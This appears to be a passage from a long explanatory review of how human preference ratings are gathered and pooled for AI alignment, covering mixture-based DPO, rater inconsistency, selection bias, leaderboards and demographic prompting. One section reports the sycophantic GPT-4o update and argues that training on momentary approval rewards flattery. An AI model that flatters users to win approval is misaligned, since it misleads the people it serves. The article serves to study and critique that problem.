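The table shows how often the resulting assistants ranked phrases correctly, where guessing would give 50%. For methods that produce several assistants, the researchers matched each personality with the assistant that suited it best. The last column weights the personalities by their share of the population.

| Method | P1 (30%) | P2 (30%) | P3 (40%) | Average |
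|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate DPO for each true type | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% | 74.4% |
| EM-DPO, three options | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| EM-DPO, two options | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% | 58.0% |
| Simple clustering, three options | 56.0% | 56.2% | 59.1% | 57.3% |
| Simple clustering, two options | 54.4% | 54.7% | 58.4% | 56.1% |
| Ordinary DPO, one assistant | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% | 58.0% |

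Ordinary DPO does little better than guessing for P1 and P2, whose choices cancel out, and learns mostly what P3 wants. With two options, EM-DPO has the same average as ordinary DPO and does worse for P1. This fits the theory, since single choices between two phrases don't contain the information needed to find the opposed types.

Three options help only a little. EM-DPO improves on ordinary DPO by 5 points for P1 and 7 for P2, but does 3 points worse for P3. Chidambaram and colleagues describe the three-option version as the most accurate, which is true for P1 and P2 but not P3. They report using 256 evaluation examples, so a 3-point difference could easily be chance. A choice among three phrases also contains more information than a choice between two, so some of the improvement may come from having more data. All the versions perform far worse than training with known types.

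In another test, each simulated person answered 32 questions, with answers drawn from opinion polls in Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. EM-DPO was more accurate than ordinary DPO by 3 points for Britain and 1 point for Pakistan, but slightly less accurate for Indonesia and Mexico. Even training separate assistants on people's true nationalities gave similar results, so there was little room for improvement.

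EM-DPO can settle on a poor solution if the initial grouping is bad, and real preferences may not fall into distinct types. The developer also has to work out which assistant to give each new user. If the developer can't tell, Chidambaram and colleagues propose merging the assistants into one, using a fairness rule called minimax regret.

### Disclosing what the data leave open

A reward model can fit pooled votes well and still be badly wrong about the groups that cast them. *Position: Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure for Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, simulates two groups with opposing preferences over five attributes. When the conflict was strong, the fitted model gave almost no weight to any attribute. Its mean squared error was 0.008 for the pooled votes but between 0.06 and 0.07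 for the groups. If these are errors in predicted choice probabilities, the model was typically off by about 9 percentage points for the pool and 25 for each group.

The simulation also varied how much the groups differed. The error within groups was 1.08 times the pooled error when the groups did not differ, and 4.32 times the pooled error when they differed most. A developer therefore cannot rule out high error within groups by checking how well a model fits the pooled data. Because the simulated groups were designed to conflict, these figures do not show how often real reward models have this problem.

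The paper proposes that research on serving people with different values should disclose four things:

- Which subgroups the raters came from and in what proportions.
- What the data imply about preferences within each subgroup, including the remaining uncertainty.
- How large the identification gap is, meaning how much about the subgroups the pooled data leave undetermined.
- How much the conclusions change under different starting assumptions about the mixture of subgroups.

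Disclosing the starting assumptions is especially useful here because collecting more data may not reduce their influence, as it normally would. In the population whose two halves have opposite preferences, a researcher who began by thinking that people were probably split over length would still think so after a billion anonymous comparisons, and one who began by suspecting a split over friendliness would still suspect it.

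## Whether a recorded rating expresses a person's values

A rating records what a person clicked. To infer the person's values from it, a developer has to assume that the click expresses a preference and that the preference reflects something the person cares about. Either assumption can fail for a single rater, before any ratings are combined, so the problem would remain even if the developer kept every rater's identity, collected hundreds of answers from each person and combined them without distortion.

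### Ratings that change when nothing else does

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same policy question months apart, many gave answers almost unrelated to their earlier ones. They seemed to have answered without having an opinion, and Converse called such answers non-attitudes. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues looked for non-attitudes in two datasets of AI feedback (*Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, 2026, formerly titled *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*). In PRISM, about 1,500 people from 75 countries scored chatbots' responses from 1 to 100. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored the harmfulness of requests to a chatbot from 0 to 100.

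The researchers call a rater inconsistent on a pair of items if the prompts are nearly the same but the scores differ by at least 15 points. By this rule, the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs, and the median PluriHarms rater on 37%.

The PRISM figure probably exaggerates the problem, because the rule requires similar prompts but not similar responses. It can therefore count someone as inconsistent for correctly scoring a good response much higher than a bad response to the same question. A narrower count in the same paper includes 136 inconsistent pairs, but only 65 of them had identical responses, and 44 of those 65 came from the same model.

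Those 44 cases are better evidence. In each one, the same person scored exactly the same response to the same prompt on different occasions, and the scores differed by 35 points on average. The researchers sorted them into four categories:

| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater has no real preference | 25 | A standard reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference: the rater forms a judgement on the spot | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
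| Measurement artefact: the rater is confused or inattentive | 4 | A reply that merely repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person scored 63 and 85 |

The researchers sorted the cases largely by whether they could imagine anyone having a stable preference about the response. They classified every inconsistent score for a greeting or a thank-you as a non-attitude, which is close to restating the definition. Because they sorted only inconsistent cases, the figure of 25 out of 44 doesn't show how common non-attitudes are in PRISM as a whole.

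PluriHarms tested whether wording changed people's scores, using three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent. In 17% of the comparisons, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

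Averaging over many people removes some of these effects but not others. For two similar questions about finding weaknesses in software, 22% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart, but the differences cancelled out and the averages were 48 and 49. The differences did not cancel out for the two reactor requests, which averaged 80 and 65. Adding raters would make the estimate of that 15-point gap more precise, but it would not show which average to believe.

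### Removing the inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues also examined what happens to majority verdicts when a developer leaves out inconsistent raters. They used a different measure of consistency, which compares how much a rater's scores vary within one theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across random prompts. Raters who were more consistent by this measure gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the others.

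The researchers then drew five raters at a time and labelled each request harmful or harmless by majority vote. They report that removing the less consistent half of the raters changed the label for 18.6% of requests. In their appendix, however, they report that 17 labels changed when only the more consistent raters voted, and 11 when only the less consistent ones did. PluriHarms has 150 requests, so the 18.6% seems to combine both counts. If so, removing the less consistent raters changed about 11% of the labels.

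That is still a lot of labels, but it isn't clear that the new ones are better. The measure doesn't use repeated ratings, so it can penalise people for making distinctions. A question about where the head of Goldman Sachs went to college got an average harm score of 6, while one about the personal details that a school keeps on its pupils got 51. Both could count as privacy, so a rater who scored them 5 and 95 would look inconsistent, while one who scored everything about privacy at 80 would look reliable. Some of the 13-point difference may also be a ceiling effect, since someone who finds nearly everything in a theme extremely harmful has little room to vary.

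Consistency also varied gradually among raters, so there is no distinct group of bad raters to remove. Age, politics and personality predicted almost none of this variation. The theme affected consistency more than the rater did, which suggests that developers should look for questions that produce unstable answers before they look for inconsistent raters.

A fairer test would ask people to rate some items again. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 others in between, and estimate that repeating 5% would add about 5% to the cost. But this test can't always separate carelessness from ambivalence. The political scientist John Zaller argued that people hold several considerations about an issue and answer based on whichever ones come to mind. Someone who finds the neutral reply about Kanye West both fair and evasive might well score it 87 one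 day and 54 another. If the developer discards ratings from people like this, the result will reflect only those who saw one side.

It therefore seems sensible to discard unstable scores for greetings but keep those on contested questions, perhaps averaging each person's repeated answers. The researchers similarly recommend excluding non-attitudes but asking more carefully about constructed preferences. They leave open whether such filtering produces a better reward model.

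### Choosing between acceptable answers

Even a consistent rater can leave a misleading record if raters must choose a single winner. For example, a user might ask when Malaysia became independent. Malaya gained independence in 1957, and in 1963 it joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. A rater who would accept either date still has to pick one in a pairwise comparison, and the choice then looks like a preference.

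In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge AI responses to 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work. Three people saw each prompt. Each marked three responses as acceptable or not, accepting as many as they liked, and explained their choices.

People accepted more than one response 70% of the time. For 79% of prompts, at least two responses were each acceptable to two or more of the three judges, so keeping only the most popular response would discard another with majority support. For 41% of prompts, responses tied for first place, so a developer who wanted one winner would have to choose arbitrarily.

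The 79% is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and accepting at random at that rate would have given at least two responses a majority on about 80% of prompts. Three judges per prompt are also too few to show much about which responses have broad support. The written reasons do suggest that participants thought about their answers. For example, they accepted a second response about showing solidarity with Gaza at work because it balanced moral principle against career risk. The study gives firmer evidence that these 20 people usually found more than one answer acceptable, which a forced choice would have hidden.

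A reward model scores every answer, so it keeps some information about the runner-up. But its scores are only relative, so they don't show which answers a person would find acceptable. To learn that, a developer would have to ask raters directly. Those judgments can't replace comparisons, because someone may accept two answers and still strongly prefer one.

### Who chooses to rate

Paid raters score what the developer gives them, but thumbs ratings come only from users who choose to give one. Suppose an assistant has 1,000 users, of whom 800 are satisfied and 200 are annoyed. If 1% of the satisfied users and 5% of the annoyed ones rate it, the developer gets 8 thumbs up and 10 thumbs down. Approval in the recorded ratings is then 44%, although 80% of users are satisfied.

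The error could as easily go the other way. Delighted users might press the button often, while disappointed ones close the window. More ratings of the same kind would not correct the error, because they would only give a more precise picture of the people who rate. Without an assumption about the users who did not rate, those 18 ratings show only that between 0.8% and 99% of all users are satisfied.

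Assigning users to models at random does not solve this, since the people in each group still decide whether to rate. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it planned to add an opt-in "alpha" phase for some models, in which interested users could give feedback before release. Such volunteers may be very good at finding faults, but they are a poor sample for estimating how many users a fault would bother. Picking users at random and trying hard to get an answer from all of them would give a better estimate.

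Paid studies have a milder form of the same problem. Chua and colleagues selected 44 of the 53 people who registered, and only 20 remained after dropouts and data filtering. People who complete a long rating task may be more patient readers than ordinary users, and perhaps more tolerant of long answers.

### Approval in the moment

A thumbs-up may record how a user felt about a reply when they read it, which can differ from what they would say about it a week later. The GPT-4o update is the best-known example, although people often remember OpenAI's explanation as simpler than it was.

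OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April 2025, said that thumbs ratings were part of the company's usual training and that this update had focused too much on short-term feedback. Three days later, a longer account from OpenAI called the ratings an additional signal. Neither account attributes the sycophancy to the thumbs data alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, including changes to memory and data freshness, had each looked beneficial but had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI added that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable replies and had probably amplified the problem.

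Collecting ratings from more users does not correct a bias that most of them share. Accidental clicks on the wrong button tend to cancel out. But if most people are slightly more likely to approve of a reply that flatters them, a million ratings will measure that tendency very accurately, and training will reward flattery. The assistant could then become more flattering even if every one of those users would, on reflection, prefer candour.

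OpenAI did not publish evidence that the people who liked the update later changed their minds, so this remains an interpretation. User feedback also helped reveal the problem, since it was among the signals the company monitored in the two days after release.

OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In August, it said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it was improving how it measured long-term usefulness, and that it also paid attention to whether people came back daily, weekly or monthly. This is probably better than counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but coming back is also a choice that may not reflect a person's values. A lonely person might return every day to an assistant that flatters them and still wish they didn't.

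### Preferences as a stand-in for values

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that even a stable, considered preference is a poor substitute for a person's values. A preference only ranks two options and leaves out the reason. The reasons come from richer concepts such as honesty, humour or health, which people use to work out their preferences in each situation. Suppose two users both prefer a blunt answer about a business plan, one because she values honesty and the other because he is in a hurry. Their choices are identical, but they may want very different answers about a frightening diagnosis, and a model that has learned only their choices has no good way to predict this.

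Their second argument is that people can't always weigh one value against another. Someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy where they risk severe poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. They may think that neither option is better and that the two aren't equal either. A reward model can't represent this, because two scores are either equal or one is higher.

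Preferences also change as people learn, reflect, and adapt to what is available to them, sometimes in oppressive or addictive surroundings. An assistant that influences what its users want could end up satisfying preferences it helped to create. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that preferences mix values indiscriminately with other signals, and that companies have learned to exploit people under the guise of serving their preferences. According to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), current training methods still treat preferences as uniform and unchanging, even when developers intend to respect a variety of values.

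Developers need some evidence of people's values, and no other kind is available on the same scale as recorded ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that models trained on people's choices work well in practice, but point out that the tests may share the flaws of the training data. Asking people directly about their values also has problems. People readily endorse abstract principles they have never seriously considered, and they may respond differently to "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users".

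Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that choices are useful evidence. They think learning a score from them is reasonable for narrow tasks, such as planning a trip or checking maths homework, where people can usually say how much one consideration matters relative to another. They also point out that raters usually apply a standard such as helpfulness instead of saying what they would want as users. On this view, the choices "merely serve as data" about what makes a good assistant, and society should settle that standard by agreement.

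The reply is therefore a good defence of collecting people's choices, but a weaker defence of training an assistant to be chosen as often as possible. Similarly, a doctor learns a lot by asking patients where it hurts, but could reduce complaints by prescribing strong painkillers to everyone without treating the cause of their pain.

Random inconsistency in people's answers has a limited effect on an estimate of what the population chooses on average, because much of it cancels out. It has a larger effect on an estimate based on only a few dozen answers from one person. It can also make two people with the same tastes appear to disagree, so any comparison between people has to correct for it.

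## How much people differ from the pooled result and from their own group

A public leaderboard pools many users' votes into one ranking of AI models, and people often use it to choose a model. This makes sense only if their own ranking would resemble the pooled one. Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, compared the two for 115 Chatbot Arena users and found little resemblance.

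The dataset contains votes from 13,383 people. The researchers kept those with at least 25 votes, ranked the 20 models separately for each person, and calculated how strongly each ranking correlated with the overall one.

When the researchers scored the models with the Bradley–Terry formula, the average correlation was 0.04, and 57% of users had correlations below 0.1. When they used Elo ratings, a method from chess that adjusts both models' scores after every vote, the average was 0.43. They conclude that many users have fundamentally different preferences and that a single leaderboard misleads those users.

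### If everyone shared one ranking

The votes may not support that conclusion. The following rough check is calculated from the published figures and is not part of the study.

The average user asked 59 questions. Each vote compares two models, so 59 votes give each of the 20 models about six appearances. Suppose a user would prefer a certain model half the time in the long run. In six comparisons, that model has about a one-in-three chance of winning two or fewer, and the same chance of winning four or more. A user with only 25 votes sees each model two or three times. Users with identical tastes would therefore end up with quite different rankings.

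Gârbacea and colleagues tested whether their average correlations differed from zero, the value expected if individual rankings were unrelated to the overall one. To show that people disagree, they would need to compare those averages with the correlation expected if everyone shared one ranking.

Suppose everyone does, and the models' true win rates are spread evenly between 30% and 70%. With six appearances per model, the expected correlation between one user's results and the true win rates is about

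√[0.0133 / (0.0133 + 0.0401)] = 0.50

where 0.0133 is the variance of the true win rates and 0.0401 is the variance that chance adds. For someone with 25 votes, the expected correlation falls to 0.35. An average of 0.43 is therefore roughly what the study would have found if nobody disagreed about anything.

This depends on how much the models differ in quality. If their true win rates ran from 20% to 80%, the expected correlation for the average user would be 0.67, and 0.43 would suggest some real disagreement. To avoid guessing, a researcher could randomly reassign the actual votes to 115 imaginary users, giving each as many votes as a real user had, and repeat the analysis. If the imaginary users' rankings matched the overall one no better than the real users' did, the test would give no evidence that it matters who voted.

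The Bradley–Terry figure of 0.04 is harder to explain, because it is too low even for noise of this kind. Elo and Bradley–Terry use the same formula for the chance of winning, on different scales, and both were applied to the same votes, so the gap between 0.43 and 0.04 must come from the methods. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that Bradley–Terry is more sensitive to individual preferences, while Elo smooths them towards the aggregate. But each user's Elo ratings start out equal and use only that user's votes, so smoothing would pull the models towards a tie rather than towards the overall order.

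The Bradley–Terry fit probably fails with so few votes. A model that wins every comparison has no finite score, because a higher score always fits better, and a model with a true win rate of 70% has a 12% chance of winning all six comparisons. This explanation is a guess, but it seems more likely than users having almost unrelated rankings that only one of the two methods can detect.

The study also has better evidence of real differences. The researchers predicted each user's scores for the models from the topics and writing style of that user's questions. This reduced the error by 35% for Elo and 12% for Bradley–Terry, compared with predicting the average scores for everyone. Nobody can predict noise, so this suggests that some of the variation is real. However, the researchers chose the design of their prediction model by how well it did on the same 18 users they used to report the result,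 so part of the improvement may be luck. A programmer might also rank models differently from a novelist because some models write better code, even if the two agree about what makes a good answer.

### How noise lowers a correlation

The psychologist Charles Spearman showed in 1904 how measurement error makes two things look less related than they are:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

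Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that reflects lasting differences rather than chance. The pooled ranking uses so many votes that its reliability is close to 1. In the example with win rates from 30% to 70%, an individual ranking has a reliability of about 0.25. Noise therefore multiplies the correlation between the two rankings by about 0.5, the square root of 0.25, so an observed correlation of 0.43 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.86.

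Comparing two users with each other is even less accurate, because both rankings are noisy. If each ranking has a reliability of 0.25, the rankings of two people with exactly the same tastes would correlate at only 0.25.

A researcher can estimate how reliable each person's ranking is by splitting their votes into two random halves, ranking the models from each half, and correlating the two rankings. Each of these rankings uses only half the votes, so their correlation, r, understates the reliability of the full ranking, which is about 2r / (1 + r). If r were 0.14, for example, the full ranking would have a reliability of about 0.25. This needs no new data, although 25 votes may be too few to split.

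Repeating questions reveals more, because a person who votes differently in each half may be reacting to different prompts. Showing people the same answers again rules this out. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) reports a retest of this kind, in which 2,057 people answered 49 questions twice. After subtracting each question's average answer, the researchers divided the remaining variation into three parts:

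| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Lasting differences specific to a question | 55% |
| Lasting tendency to give higher or lower answers in general | 6% |
| Noise | 39% |

People therefore differ a great deal in lasting ways. The questions did not ask people to compare chatbot replies, so the shares could be quite different for AI feedback. But the shares show that a single general score for each person can miss most of what distinguishes them, and that two people who agree about one question may well disagree about the next.

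### PRISM's evidence of disagreement

PRISM, the dataset that Ghafouri and colleagues searched for non-attitudes, comes from a study of how people differ. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 participants talked to 21 models about subjects of their choice, including values and controversial topics. They began each conversation by scoring replies from up to four models.

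Before these conversations, participants rated how much various qualities mattered to them in an AI model. They largely agreed about factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness, which averaged 86 to 89 out of 100. They disagreed much more about whether a model should reflect their own values. That quality averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26, so many people were strongly for or against it.

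Kirk and colleagues also looked for the model that would satisfy the most people. In the US sample, the best one had a 45% chance of being a person's favourite when shown alongside three others picked at random. They conclude that we shouldn't expect a single model to satisfy everyone.

That is probably true, but the 45% doesn't establish it. Suppose every user has the same tastes, and the best model gives the better answer 70% of the time against any one rival. It would then win 44% of four-way contests under the Bradley–Terry model extended to several options. It would lose the rest because another model happened to answer that prompt better, or because the user was inconsistent. The results would show lasting disagreement only if the same people kept choosing the same rival.

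The rankings also changed with the participants' location. PaLM 2 fell four places among people in the United States compared with its overall rank, LLaMA-7B fell seven places in Asia, and Mistral-7B rose seven in Africa. But when Kirk and colleagues drew random samples of 100 people from the whole dataset, the best of the top ten models also varied from sample to sample. With 21 models and several regions, a few large moves could easily occur by chance. Larger groups make such comparisons much less noisy, and *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) describes a much larger project of this kind, which recruited 23,404 people in Britain and the United States and divided them by age, ethnicity, politics and country.

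The rankings also changed with the topic of conversation. One model, Zephyr-7B, did well on controversial topics but not in conversations where people could ask about anything, while Claude 2 did the reverse. Since different groups tended to raise different topics, a difference between groups may partly reflect what they asked about. Kirk and colleagues therefore looked at people who had asked nearly the same thing. For instance, seven religious and seven non-religious people had asked whether God exists, and their scores still differed. The topic therefore can't be the whole explanation, but random inconsistency hasn't been ruled out, and the participants did not all see the same replies.

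PRISM gives clearer evidence that the choice of raters can affect a minority. The researchers simulated letting 100 people choose one model for everyone. When all 100 were white participants from the US sample, the models they chose seemed to do slightly better for the population as a whole than those chosen by a representative sample. The all-white panel's models did worse for people who were not white, but a developer that checked only the population average would still have preferred that panel.

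### Differences within and between countries

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, the paper that introduced Meta's Community Alignment dataset, includes a separate survey of 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples of 3,000 each from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as for travel advice or a wedding toast, and chose among four replies to each.

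Most sets of replies varied along one of two dimensions that sociologists use to compare cultures. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular ones. The second runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression. The researchers scored each choice 0 for one end of the dimension, 1 for the other and 0.5 for a balanced reply, then averaged each person's scores.

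People within every country varied widely on both dimensions, but the countries looked much alike. The two dimensions explained little of the variation between countries, though they explain a good deal of it in international surveys about religion, abortion and national pride. The researchers suggest this may be because the requests were everyday and non-political. For example, someone's view of abortion may have little to do with the kind of wedding toast they like.

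The comparison between countries is fairly secure, because averaging over 3,000 people removes nearly all the noise. The variation between individuals is less certain. If the requests were divided evenly between the two dimensions, each person made only about seven choices on each. Even if everyone picked at random among the traditional, balanced and secular replies, a quarter of people would score below 0.35 or above 0.65, and some would appear to have strong values at either end. This calculation is not in the paper. Real preferences probably account for some of the spread, but the spread alone can't show how much. Comparing each person's scores on two halves of the requests would help to measure this.

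The researchers also compared people's scores with those of 21 language models. The models' English replies were nearly all secular and oriented towards self-expression, and their scores matched those of only 41% of people. Noise in the individual scores makes this percentage uncertain too, but the models clearly gave a narrower range of replies than people were willing to choose.

This narrow range can make disagreement look smaller than it is. When a model wrote four replies to a request in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets contained a traditional reply and 30% contained one that expressed survival values, so someone who would have preferred a traditional reply usually couldn't choose one. When the researchers asked a model for four replies with diverse values, these figures rose to 60% and 53%. They used this method to build the Community Alignment dataset. Feedback can therefore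 hide differences between people because the replies on offer are too similar, though it can also exaggerate them because each person gives few answers.

### Models tuned to different groups

If groups rate answers differently, training on each group's ratings might produce noticeably different assistants. Ali, Zhao and colleagues tested this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (AAAI 2026), using ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five replies to gender-related prompts for qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness.

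Men rated the replies as 18% less toxic than women did. Black participants rated them 44% higher for emotional awareness than white participants did, and conservatives rated them about 27% higher than liberals did. These percentages come from a regression for ordered categories, so they probably describe differences in the odds of a higher rating, and the differences in the ratings themselves would be smaller.

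The researchers trained separate versions of seven language models on the ratings of contrasting groups. GPT-4o-mini then scored the new models' replies:

| Ratings compared | Quality scored | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Women's minus men's | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Liberals' minus conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White minus Black participants' | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |

These differences, which the researchers also describe as about 3 to 5 percentage points, are small compared with the overall effect of training. Training on everyone's individual ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242 compared with no training, while training on only the majority's rating of each reply reduced it by 0.158. Keeping or discarding disagreement therefore made more than twice as much difference as whether the raters were men or women.

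Ali and colleagues found three statistically significant differences, each in the same direction across the seven models. But in each contrast, every model learned from the same two sets of raters, so the results are not independent tests of whether men and women differ. A useful control would be to divide the raters into two groups at random, train a model on each, and measure how far apart the results are.

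A score from GPT-4o-mini also doesn't show which assistant a group would prefer. To find out, the researchers would need to ask women and men to compare the two models. Women might prefer the model trained on women's ratings, but men might prefer it too.

People within each group disagreed a lot as well. On a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, toxicity ratings scored 0.38 among women and the same among men. The other groups ranged from 0.33 for conservatives to 0.44 for Black participants. A model trained on one group's ratings still combines the ratings of people who disagree, so it can misrepresent a member of that group much as an ordinary reward model can misrepresent a member of the public.

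### From a group to one of its members

Suppose two groups are the same size, and 60% of one and 40% of the other prefer a certain response. With enough raters, a developer could be almost certain that the groups differ. But knowing someone's group would raise the chance of correctly guessing that person's preference only from 50% to 60%.

Half of all people prefer the response, so without the label a guess is right 50% of the time. With the label, the developer can guess "yes" for everyone in the first group and "no" for everyone in the second, and be right 60% of the time. The share of the variance that the label explains is

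(0.6 − 0.5)² / (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.01 / 0.25 = 4%

Two people agree 52% of the time if they are from the same group and 48% of the time if they are from different groups. Guessing from agreement alone whether two people belong to the same group would therefore be hardly better than chance.

Noise affects this calculation too, since no label can predict random inconsistency. If 39% of the variation were noise, as in the retest of 2,057 people, the label would still explain only 4/61, or nearly 7%, of the lasting differences.

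A larger gap between groups makes the label much more useful. If 80% of one group and 20% of the other preferred the response, guesses based on the label would be right 80% of the time, and the label would explain 36% of the variance. How far a developer can rely on a label varies from one kind of judgement to another, so it has to be measured.

### Predicting ratings from demographics

Demographic groups often differ in their average ratings. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) found significant differences in how groups rated the offensiveness and politeness of texts, and the largest were between age groups. Two people aged 18 to 24 gave the text "Still not as scary as autism" the highest rating for offensiveness, while most people aged 45 and over gave it the lowest. But one person in their fifties also gave it the highest rating, so a prediction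 based on age would have been wrong for that person.

*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a language model could learn to predict a person's ratings of texts from their age, gender, race and education. It trained Llama 3 8B using five combined datasets, which together contain 147,297 ratings of qualities such as offensiveness, politeness and sentiment.

Demographic details made almost no difference to the model's predictions for people it had never seen. When the model had already seen other ratings from the same people, adding their demographics did improve its predictions. But giving the model an arbitrary ID number for each person instead improved them much more, and using both was no better than using the ID alone.

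The explanation was that some people had a combination of traits that nobody else in the data shared. If only one rater is an Asian man in his sixties with a graduate degree, a model can learn his habits from the description without learning anything about Asian men, people in their sixties or people with graduate degrees. The largest gains were indeed for raters with unique combinations, and there was no consistent gain for raters with common ones.

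Developers testing whether group labels are useful should use test data from people who are not in the training data. If they split the ratings at random, the same people will usually appear in both sets, and the developers may credit group labels for accuracy that comes from recognizing individuals.

All the raters in this study lived in the United States, so it cannot show how well nationality would predict ratings. Earlier work has reached mixed conclusions. Orlikowski and colleagues mention a 2023 study by Fleisig and colleagues in which demographics improved predictions of individual ratings, while rater IDs made them worse than using the text alone. Orlikowski and colleagues suggest that the datasets or model design may explain the difference.

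Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They trained a model to predict ratings from different kinds of information about the rater, and tested it only on people not in the training data. The information included demographics, the person's earlier ratings, and "value profiles", which are short descriptions of someone's apparent values that a language model writes from some of their ratings.

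The earlier ratings were generally the most useful, followed by the value profiles and then demographics. Except on one dataset of opinion surveys, even a full set of demographic details improved predictions only slightly, and generally not by a statistically significant amount.

Sorensen and colleagues also grouped raters by the value profile that best predicted their ratings. These groups explained more of the variation than the best demographic grouping of a similar size. In a dataset of toxicity ratings, dividing people into two such groups kept about 60% of the useful information in their earlier ratings. People may therefore fall into fairly distinct groups even when age, gender and race identify those groups poorly.

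### Prompting a model with a demographic profile

Some researchers and companies skip the training and tell a language model to answer as a member of a certain group would. This is much cheaper than recruiting people, and it seems especially attractive for representing minorities who are rare among paid raters. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested this approach on 23 open-weight models, using 43,402 human ratings of politeness, offensiveness and intimacy.

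The researchers compared each group's whole distribution of ratings with the model's, because averages can hide disagreement within a group. For example, four men and four women rated the offensiveness of a comment about laws that restrict women's rights over their bodies, and the two groups' average ratings were the same. But the men all chose ratings near the middle, while two of the women found the comment not offensive at all and one found it very offensive. When they told Llama 70B to answer as a woman, it gave an 84% chance to "not offensive at all", which did not reflect the disagreement among the women.

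The researchers measured the match by calculating how far the model's predicted ratings would have to move along the five-point scale to become the group's actual ratings. They converted this distance to a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match. If every predicted rating were one step too high, the score would be 0.75.

Without any profile, all or nearly all the models matched white raters better than Black or Asian raters across the three tasks combined, and they matched people with a college degree best. Small samples explain some of the racial gap. Each text had about six ratings, so a minority group's distribution for one text might come from one or two people. Correcting for this made the gaps smaller, but most of the models still matched white raters best.

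Adding a profile moved base models, which have learned only to continue text, closer to every group's ratings. For instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow requests, the average effect was close to zero, but the direction varied by group. These models moved slightly closer to the ratings of white people and men, and further from those of Black people, Asian people and women. For Black raters, the score fell by 0.033, which is equivalent to moving 13% of the predicted ratings one step in the wrong direction. For Black women's ratings of offensiveness, it fell by 0.087.

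The models seem to have relied on stereotypes. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters scored the texts' offensiveness 0.052 above the overall average, but telling an instruction-tuned model to answer as a Black person raised its ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were only 0.003 above average, but telling the models to answer as a woman raised their ratings by 0.039. Asian raters found the emails less polite than the average rater did, but telling the models to answer as an Asian person made them rate the emails as more polite.

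Even the improvements may not show that a model understood a group. Models rated the emails as much less polite than people did, averaging 0.38 compared with 0.58. Almost any profile raised the models' ratings and so brought them closer to people's. But only 5 of 11 profiles moved the ratings in the direction in which the profiled group differed from everyone else. A developer who checked only whether a profile improved accuracy could mistake the correction of a general error for knowledge about the group.

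Occhipinti and colleagues warn against using such prompts instead of recruiting people from the groups concerned. Their tests covered only three tasks in English, but the prompts worked worst for the people they were meant to include, which makes them a poor substitute for asking those people.

### When labels help

Demographic labels are more useful when the question is closely related to the trait they describe. In the study by Sorensen and colleagues, demographics predicted answers better than value profiles did only on OpinionQA, a collection of US opinion surveys. Most of this improvement came from political affiliation, which is unsurprising when many of the questions are political. Orlikowski and colleagues cite earlier evidence that raters' backgrounds matter most when a text concerns people like them, as when LGBTQ people rate homophobic comments.

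Labels can also help more when people disagree. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) tested Llama and Qwen models on questions from US and German social surveys. Given a description of the respondent, the models predicted answers better on questions that divided people than on questions where most people agreed. Without a description, the reverse was true. The pattern was generally weaker in the German surveys, so an improvement in one country may not carry over to another.

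In the college admissions example, family income would be useful for deciding whether to mention the Pell Grant, but probably much less useful for predicting whether a student wants blunt criticism of an application essay.

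## Combining a person's own feedback with everyone else's

When someone starts using an assistant, the developer knows nothing about that person's preferences but may know a lot about other people's. The developer should therefore start from the population average and correct it using the person's own answers. The average alone would be wrong for most users, and without it the developer would have to guess until each user had given many ratings.

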